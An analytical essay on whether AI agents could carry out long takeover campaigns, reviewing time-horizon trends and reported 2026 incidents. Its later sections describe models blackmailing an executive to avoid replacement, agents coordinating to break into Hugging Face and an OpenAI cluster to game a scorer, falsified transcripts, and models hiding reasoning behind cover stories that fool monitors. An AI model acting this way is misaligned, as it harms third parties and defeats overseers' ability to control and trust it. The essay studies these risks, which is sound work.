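The doubling time of METR's time horizons has been more robust to reanalysis than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as known exactly, although some people failed and some tasks had only one or two successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for that uncertainty, and no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current rate. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend as well as the horizons, and the available data could not rule this out.

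A model's measured time horizon depends on the tasks used. On a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 38 hours, roughly three times METR's figure for the same model. But *WeirdML Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, not far from METR's.

Calling the trend "exponential" can mislead, because each doubling of a task's length need not make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a constant increase in difficulty. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so models needed little extra capability to progress from one to the other. Outside that range, each doubling of task length added a fairly constant amount of difficulty. This mildly supports extrapolating from 27 hours,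 but a statistical fit can't show whether the pattern holds for tasks far longer than any in the data.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, so claims that AI is improving exponentially or has hit a wall have no definite meaning. This seems right about capability in general, but it matters less for the premise about planning. That premise is about whether agents can do certain kinds of jobs, and "a month of skilled work" describes a job at least roughly.

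### Real work is messier

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic checks scored it. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

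In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, according to Long Yue's Wallstreetcn article on OpenAI's data (2026). But only a small part of the agents' output consisted of deciding what to work on or whether to continue.

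Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the agents' abilities were still uneven. According to Udinmwen's summary in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). OpenAI's agents therefore succeed about half the time on real research tasks roughly a tenth as long as the cleanest tasks for which METR reports the same success rate. The intern's success evidently depends heavily on working "under human direction".

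The difference is much larger at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style projections with company data on the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For the same models, the projected lengths were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. A projection for the best models in September 2026 gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the companies' figures would have been about 12 minutes and nine minutes.

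Naam's comparison seriously challenges the reading of METR's hours as a description of office work. But the 80% figures may be too harsh, because some requests that employees give to an agent may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If one in five were impossible, even a perfect agent could only just reach 80%. The 46% result is less sensitive to this problem, and it suggests a gap of about tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

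People also fail at some tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing a model's success rate at each task length with the human rate instead of a fixed 50%. On that measure, the time horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and models would match people at all task lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. METR puts little weight on its human success rates because the testers had weak incentives to finish long tasks. That is a good reason for caution, since testers who give up early lower the human success rate that models have to match.

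Whether an AI agent could carry out a long takeover plan depends on how its failures are distributed across tasks. GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, attempted METR tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that could tell these groups apart might choose a plan made up mostly of steps it can do reliably, while one that couldn't would keep running into failures. At 95% reliability per step, a 50-step plan that allows no mistakes succeeds only 8% of the time.

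### Tasks that nobody can mark automatically

An attempt to gain influence can't be checked against known correct answers, so tests of judgement may be more informative than tests of coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

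Open-ended research is another such test. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

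In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The researchers who had written the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both pieces of research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the same two cases, argues that tests limited to narrow, verifiable tasks had led people to think full automation was closer than it is.

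Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and stronger models have since replaced the ones studied. Still, the pattern is consistent with METR's results. Agents could carry out long stretches of technical work but were much weaker at deciding which work was worth doing, and a long campaign for influence would need both abilities.

### Running a shop for a year

Business simulations come closer to a campaign, because a bad order in the second week can still be losing money in the tenth. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The models had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee, over runs of more than 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every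 model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and could then no longer run the business properly. These failures had no clear connection to the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

Andon Labs later lengthened the simulation to a full year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into about $8,000 on average. It made coherent business decisions for a simulated year even though its METR horizon was about 12 hours, which shows that the METR horizon is only loosely related to the simulated time over which a model can stay coherent. Running a vending machine consists of many small decisions, and a mistake in one is usually easy to fix.

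Real customers were a harder test. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent lost money, let staff talk it into discounts, and sold metal cubes below cost. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* (December 2025) describes a later version in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where reporters persuaded the agent to give its stock away.

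These models are old now, and current ones would surely be harder to fool. Unlike METR's tasks, though, the office shops involved people who notice what an agent is doing and change their own behaviour to exploit it. People trying to stop an agent from gaining influence would do the same, and they would have a stronger motive.

### Ten thousand agents at once

AI agents can work together on a long job. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

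The effort took 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to 440 working years for a human, in less than four days. Karnofsky argued that AI systems could be dangerous through numbers alone, and numbers like these are no longer hypothetical. But it is disputed how much of the strategy came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

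Mathematics also suits large teams of agents unusually well. Thousands of agents can try different approaches, and a proof checker can identify one that works even if nearly all the others fail. A failed proof uses only computing power, but a failed attempt in an institution leaves traces, such as an odd payment or a message that somebody may read, and ten thousand agents would leave a lot of them. Feedback would also be slow, since an agent might wait months to learn whether a friendly official had become dependent on its advice.

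A team does help with the parts of a campaign that agents can carry out separately and out of sight, such as searching software for flaws or drafting thousands of plausible invoices. The result at OpenAI shows that companies can already direct agents on this scale towards one goal. It is much weaker evidence that a misaligned agent could organise such a team unnoticed, since OpenAI was paying for the computers and wanted the answer.

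### Why the AI Futures Project expects 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks the remaining gaps will close soon. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than have the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

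Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the most aggressive version of their previous model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

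They then projected forward in several ways. A linear extrapolation of the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027, though adding an estimate of the speed-up in May 2026 made it later.

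These methods agree more closely than independent methods would, because several start from the same company's data or the same estimate of acceleration. That estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from reaching other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to combine it.

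The forecast is a useful warning that the dates in the table above might be too late, but it is weaker evidence about what agents can do now. Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something close to research taste and found them poor at it, although the models were older than those in use at Anthropic by October. If Lifland and colleagues are right, agents will overcome that weakness within about a year and soon afterwards gain the skills for dealing with people that a campaign needs.

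### Could an agent carry out a long campaign?

In task length alone, agents are close to what a campaign would require. They can already complete software tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day about half the time, and fewer than three doublings of task length would bring that to a month. But a campaign against people is hard mostly because an agent would have to guess what officials or competitors want, hide its own intentions and change its plan when someone became suspicious. METR's tasks involve no such opponent, so the extrapolation provides almost no evidence about when an agent could beat one.

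The defence ministry scenario requires less than this. Its agent reroutes some supplies on Monday and approves a contract on Tuesday, and each decision would take a logistics officer an hour or so. By METR's definition, this is closer to a thousand short tasks than to one six-month task. A steady bias in how the agent makes these decisions connects them, as do the ministry's own records. The ministry's staff would also correct the small errors that would ruin an agent working alone. A system that OpenAI's researchers would call an intern could plausibly do this work now, and the ministry would keep it in place longer if it was more useful.

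The trends therefore strongly support the premise for influence that builds up through ordinary work. They support it much less for an agent that conceives a secret plan, carries it out alone for months and outwits people who are looking for it. Such an agent would need reliable judgement in situations with no predefined correct answer, where the 2026 tests found agents weakest. Those tests are recent and used recent models, but at the current pace a year is long enough for three more doublings.

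## Do present systems behave as the scenarios assume?

AI agents' skill at long tasks is dangerous only if some agents pursue aims that nobody intended and gather power as they do so. Almost all the evidence on whether they do came from laboratory tests until 2026, when agents at several AI companies broke into the computers of outside organisations that nobody had asked them to attack.

### Grading the laboratory evidence

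In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues examined how good the laboratory evidence was. They collected 19 influential studies that each tested for at least one of eight properties the literature treats as necessary for loss of control. Some studies tested for several properties, so there were 25 assessments in all.

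Three raters scored each assessment on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to. For example, a model that seems to recognise a test may only have memorised the questions. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would carry over to real use. If most of a study's scores were "reasonable", the property was rated "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the study's result. If most were cautionary, the rating was "weakly" plausible or implausible. One "insufficient" score made the study "speculative".

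| Property | Assessments | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and keeping the copies running) | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from a sound reward) | 1 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well in ways the developer did not intend) | 2 | Weakly plausible |
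| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |

The rating for deception is the most robust. When Uuk and colleagues applied stricter scoring, most of the other properties fell to "speculative", but deception kept its rating, and with generous scoring it rose to "highly plausible". However, most of the deception studies used prompts that pushed the model towards deception. These studies show that models can deceive in pursuit of a goal they were given, but not that they would do so for a goal that arose in training.

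Three assessments found evidence of situational awareness and three found evidence against it, including the best-designed study in the collection. The verdict on situational awareness is the only one that reverses depending on how strict the raters are. Of the two studies on autonomous replication, one found that models could copy themselves and the other found that they fell short on the necessary sub-tasks. Neither showed a system keeping copies running while it also had to find money and avoid detection.

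Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". The rating is low because the tests have flaws, and it does not mean that loss of control is unlikely. It covers only models available up to mid-2025 and excludes passive loss of control, so it has no bearing on whether a ministry would come to depend on its logistics agent.

Nobody can check the grading's scoring rules against a known right answer, and the raters' judgements weren't fully independent because they had access to AI-generated lists of each study's possible faults. But Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking demonstrations. This bias strengthens the result, because even that collection received only a weak grade.

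### The blackmail experiment

Three of the 25 assessments concern one study from 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an agent that reads all the email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that a new system sharing this outlook would replace it that afternoon. The emails also showed that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. Nobody suggested that Alex use the affair for blackmail. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model.

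Alex had two possible motives here, protecting its assigned goal and avoiding replacement, so the researchers also tested each alone. In the replacement-only version, Alex had no assigned goal and the new system had the same priorities. In the goal-only version, a supposed rival firm that shared Alex's goal asked for confidential defence blueprints. The emails guaranteed that Alex would keep its position, and leaking the blueprints would not have increased its influence.

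| Model | Blackmail, both motives | Blackmail, replacement only | Leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 6% |

Without either motive, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked anything, in a single run, so the misbehaviour was a response to the motives rather than random noise. Explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still high for behaviour it had been told to avoid.

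The behavior in the replacement-only column is the closest in the study to power-seeking. Anthropic could not tell how much of it came from trying to survive for its own sake, from wrongly concluding that the model's survival was good for the company, or from distrusting the story about the new system. The leaks are easier to interpret because they could not have protected or strengthened Alex, so those models harmed their employer to serve a goal written in their instructions.

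Critics can fairly call the setting contrived. The emails implied that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody else on the board was reachable in time. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The affair and the deadline also appeared close together in a short set of emails, so a model might think it was meant to use them. Anthropic acknowledged all this, and in 2025 it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

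The 96% is therefore useless as an estimate of how often an office agent would blackmail its manager. The experiment does show that most of these models would resort to blackmail in some circumstances, despite their safety training. That would matter in any institution that relied on safety training instead of limits on access to prevent such behaviour.

Anthropic also checked whether the models were playing along with a fiction. In 500 further runs, it asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. The model called it a test in 64.8% of runs and blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of those. It called the situation real in 21.4% of runs and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those. These results suggest that a more convincing setting would have produced more blackmail, but only if what a model writes about its situation reflects what drives its behaviour. The incidents of 2026 gave reasons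 to doubt that it does.

### A thousand agents and a message board

Uuk and colleagues suspect that nobody can responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous properties. OpenAI accidentally ran something close to such a test in July 2026.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, the "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some were apparently impossible.

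According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving each other notes in a shared software store in May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the security response didn't know how much the agents were communicating. In early July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. From July 10 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters before a security alert exposed them on July 19.

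Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had quickly worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have handed in the flags days earlier and passed.

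Karnofsky's argument about sheer numbers depended on AI systems coordinating, which he assumed without argument. Here, the agents coordinated without being asked. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task but might help the group. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Coordination was unusually easy for these agents because they shared a scorer and many were copies of the same model. Their success is fairly strong evidence that copies inside one organisation can coordinate, but weak evidence that systems from rival developers would.

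Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

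METR also found that agents had made false entries about their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests of the method. Whenever agents explained why they wanted to tamper with their transcripts, their aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But a false log also misleads any person who reads it, and METR could not rule out subtler falsifications that its AI-assisted search had missed.

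OpenAI traced the incident to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Reward hacking and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The company had also run the tests without the protections it gives customers. In a later evaluation, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The company regained control, so the incident was a loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition only if the cost of recovery counts as extreme.

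### Claude's attacks on real companies

Anthropic made a similar disclosure after OpenAI's. It searched its own records and eventually screened about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic (2026) described four incidents in a September assessment. All happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

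In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Earlier, it had searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so that it could sign up for email.

The other three models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model tested whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. The model usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed that moment, so it was partly luck that it stopped the first time. An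 early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it could no longer reach its target and tried to abandon the task, but could not. It then broke into outside systems.

Anthropic changed its mind about what these cases meant. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account of three of them. Anthropic then considered them closer to operational failures, because Claude had kept describing the real internet as a simulation. By September, the company had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to admit that it might do harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased, because they had interpreted the evidence in whatever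 way let them continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

The investigation also found that Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable. It now regrets that decision and thinks that leaving out the exercises probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. In Cotra's 2022 scenario, a company under competitive pressure took only the obvious precautions. Anthropic, though known for caution, had a better precaution ready and dropped it on limited evidence for the sake of usability.

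There were other cases that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5, which had deliberately been given internet access, took unauthorised actions online. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). Google confirmed similar behaviour by Gemini (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

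### Were the agents just doing their jobs?

Some of the facts favour a milder reading of these incidents. People had told the agents to hack something, removed the usual safeguards and, in OpenAI's case, set some unsolvable tasks. In Anthropic's cases, they had also given the agents false information about where they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported OpenAI's position that the models acted as they did because they were trying to complete the evaluations. On this view, the agents tried too hard to follow bad instructions, and better-built test environments would have prevented the incidents.

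This explanation of the agents' motive agrees with both investigations, but it is less convincing as a defence. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit software, while the agents pursued a passing score, harming an unrelated company. That meets the ordinary definition of misalignment, and OpenAI itself used the word. False instructions also cannot explain why agents continued after noticing they were out of bounds. The comparison with employees weakens the defence further, because a security tester who broke into a stranger's database to improve a test score would probably be prosecuted.

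The milder reading is a sound objection to the stronger claim that these agents had secret plans of their own, and it also limits how far the results extend. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Its follow-up tests only partly support this. In simulated software and data-engineering jobs that no agent could finish without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs. An institution's agent will sometimes face a task like that, for example when a budget rule makes a delivery target unreachable.

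### Newer models and everyday use

Later models did better on these tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. On the boundary-crossing jobs, Opus 5 scored 15% and Mythos 5.1 scored 0%. None of Anthropic's released models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude that researchers deliberately trained to hack its rewards did so in 38% of runs. This difference supports the idea that the behaviour comes largely from what training rewards, and that developers can reduce it.

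Biased reasoning has become less common too. Anthropic built 12 scenarios to provoke it and had an AI grader score each run from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

Newer models have not always been safer, though. In the hacking exercise, the older Claude Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs, about a quarter of Mythos 5's rate, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate at 12%. The ranking also depends on the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst on the boundary-crossing jobs, at 70%. Anthropic warns that such tests may not rank its models precisely, but gaps this wide suggest that an organisation's exposure depends heavily on which model it buys, even from a single company.

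Records of everyday use are harder to turn into rates. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, looks for scheming and deception in conversations users have shared publicly. It counted 698 incidents in about 183,000 transcripts, or roughly one in 260. People are more likely to post a conversation in which an AI did something alarming, which inflates that figure, but they can't post deception they never noticed, which lowers it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the count shows that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories but not how common it is. Bollinger and colleagues, who recommend this kind of monitoring, noted in June 2026 that nobody had yet confirmed a real-world loss of control.

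### When the model suspects a test

Low rates of harmful behavior in tests are less reassuring because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the blackmail scenario was real, the model called it a test about two-thirds of the time. Uuk and colleagues leaned against models having situational awareness as a whole, which is compatible with this result because a model can suspect a test without understanding much else about itself. Suspicion is the part of situational awareness that matters for interpreting test results.

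Testers can't tell from a low rate of rule-breaking alone how a model would behave outside tests. A model might behave perfectly whenever it suspects a test and break the rules half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, testers will see it break the rules in 5% of all runs (10% × 50%). A model that breaks the rules 5% of the time everywhere would get the same score, but the first model would be far more dangerous in a ministry, where it would have less reason to suspect a test.

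A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort bad results. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. Some of them might have behaved better in a setting they thought was real. In the blackmail experiment, however, Claude Opus 4 did more harm when it said the situation was real. The effect of suspicion seems to vary with the model and the task, so testers can't apply a single correction for it.

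A model's claims about its surroundings may also be excuses. When Anthropic gave the record of the Mythos 5 incident to one of its AI monitoring systems, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, apparently because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation persuaded it. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half.

### Breaking rules for a task, or holding on to power

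An agent that breaks rules to finish a task has no use for its gains once the task is over. An agent with a lasting aim to hold power might instead keep access that no current task required, carry the same aim from one job to the next, or accept a worse score to protect its position.

The evidence for the first kind of behaviour is now strong. METR (2026) concluded in a June progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The July incidents were more serious than any before them, but both investigations also traced the agents' behaviour to the task they had been given. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency and OpenAI's agents collected passwords as means to a goal that somebody had set,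 which is instrumental convergence on a small scale.

Parts of the Hugging Face incident come closer to the second kind. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access and login details because these might be useful to the group. Agents also went on keeping a message board after the first one was lost. The episode most like a seizure of power was the agents' capture of administrator control over OpenAI's own cluster. It came mostly after the period that METR examined, so independent evidence about motive is weakest where it would be most useful. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

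The defence ministry's agent in the scenarios therefore needs only dispositions that present systems already have. It has to pursue a measure of success past the limits its operators intended and give them plausible explanations, and agents have done both. The power-seeking agent that spends weeks preparing to escape an evaluation, by contrast, needs an aim that outlasts its task. The blackmail experiment is still among the closest things to a demonstration of such an aim, although it gave the model few choices and put it under threat of imminent shutdown. Stronger evidence may be lacking partly because agents have worked for only short periods. Each run in Anthropic's cases involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which leaves an agent little time to use any power it accumulates. An agent that an institution kept in the same post for a year would have much more time.

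## Why do many accounts begin inside the AI developer?

How much an agent could do in a year in the same post depends on which institution employs it. Five measures help to compare access points. The first is reach, the number of people and organisations that depend on the institution. The second is whether the access point opens others. The third is speed, because people can interrupt harm that takes months rather than seconds. The fourth is reversibility, which depends on whether people can undo the damage and manage without the agent while they do so. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, so a government can still withdraw a leading model. The fifth is how many people could refuse to go along, which ranges from thousands of soldiers in a coup to possibly nobody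 for an automated payment.

Stix and colleagues list AI research and development, the military and critical national infrastructure as examples of high-stakes settings, without ranking them. They want organisations to check whether a failure in one system could cascade into others, which is much like asking which other systems an AI could reach from a given access point.

An AI developer has enormous reach, provides a way into many other access points, and employs few people who could refuse. It looks less dangerous in terms of speed, because training a new model takes months. The company might be able to reverse the harm by returning to an older model, but it may not learn in time that something is wrong.

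### Models that help to build their successors

Internal deployment is an AI company's use of its own models, released or not, for its own work. In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark judged that AI could already automate a major component of AI research and development. He noted that engineers increasingly have models write code, write the tests and check the code. If copies of one model do all three jobs, a flaw they share can go undetected at every stage. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes another Anthropic employee, Nat McAleese, who thought Claude Opus 4.5 could barely code but had since almost stopped writing code personally.

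Some of these models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2.

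An unreleased model faces fewer outside checks. Customers, academics and competitors start probing a public model as soon as it appears, but only testers the company invites can examine an internal one. Outside testers have found problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in hacking tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

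A misaligned model could influence its successors through the data it generates for them, the training code it writes, or the safety tests it runs on them. The tests may become the most important of these routes. The summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Ajeya Cotra describes every AI company's safety plan as to "use AI to make AI safe" (80000_Hours, 2026, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*). A model that did this work dishonestly could approve a successor that is also misaligned.

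However, developers can't reliably give a model the aims they want, and a model trying to pass its own aims to a successor would face the same problem. Crude influence, such as leaving a weakness in the monitoring software, is much easier because it doesn't require knowing how to shape another model's goals.

The successor would then go to customers. A fault in the underlying model would affect every ministry, bank and hospital that uses it, even if they have no connection to one another, whereas a fault confined to one ministry's agent would affect only that ministry. A government that carefully separated its departments' networks could still have the same unreliable model in all of them.

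### The companies in late 2026

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities. Its CEO, Sam Altman, described the delay as the kind of step the company had always promised to take if capabilities advanced faster than safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious company in public. Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

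By November, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether some models should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

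Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts to monitor it. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely, or wrote a "cover story" that would satisfy whoever was checking.

One option under debate was to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from criminals who might misuse them, but it would do nothing about a misaligned model, and it would concentrate the strongest models inside the developer, where they could do most to shape later ones. Anthropic acknowledged the problem in its reply to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training, that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow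 for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

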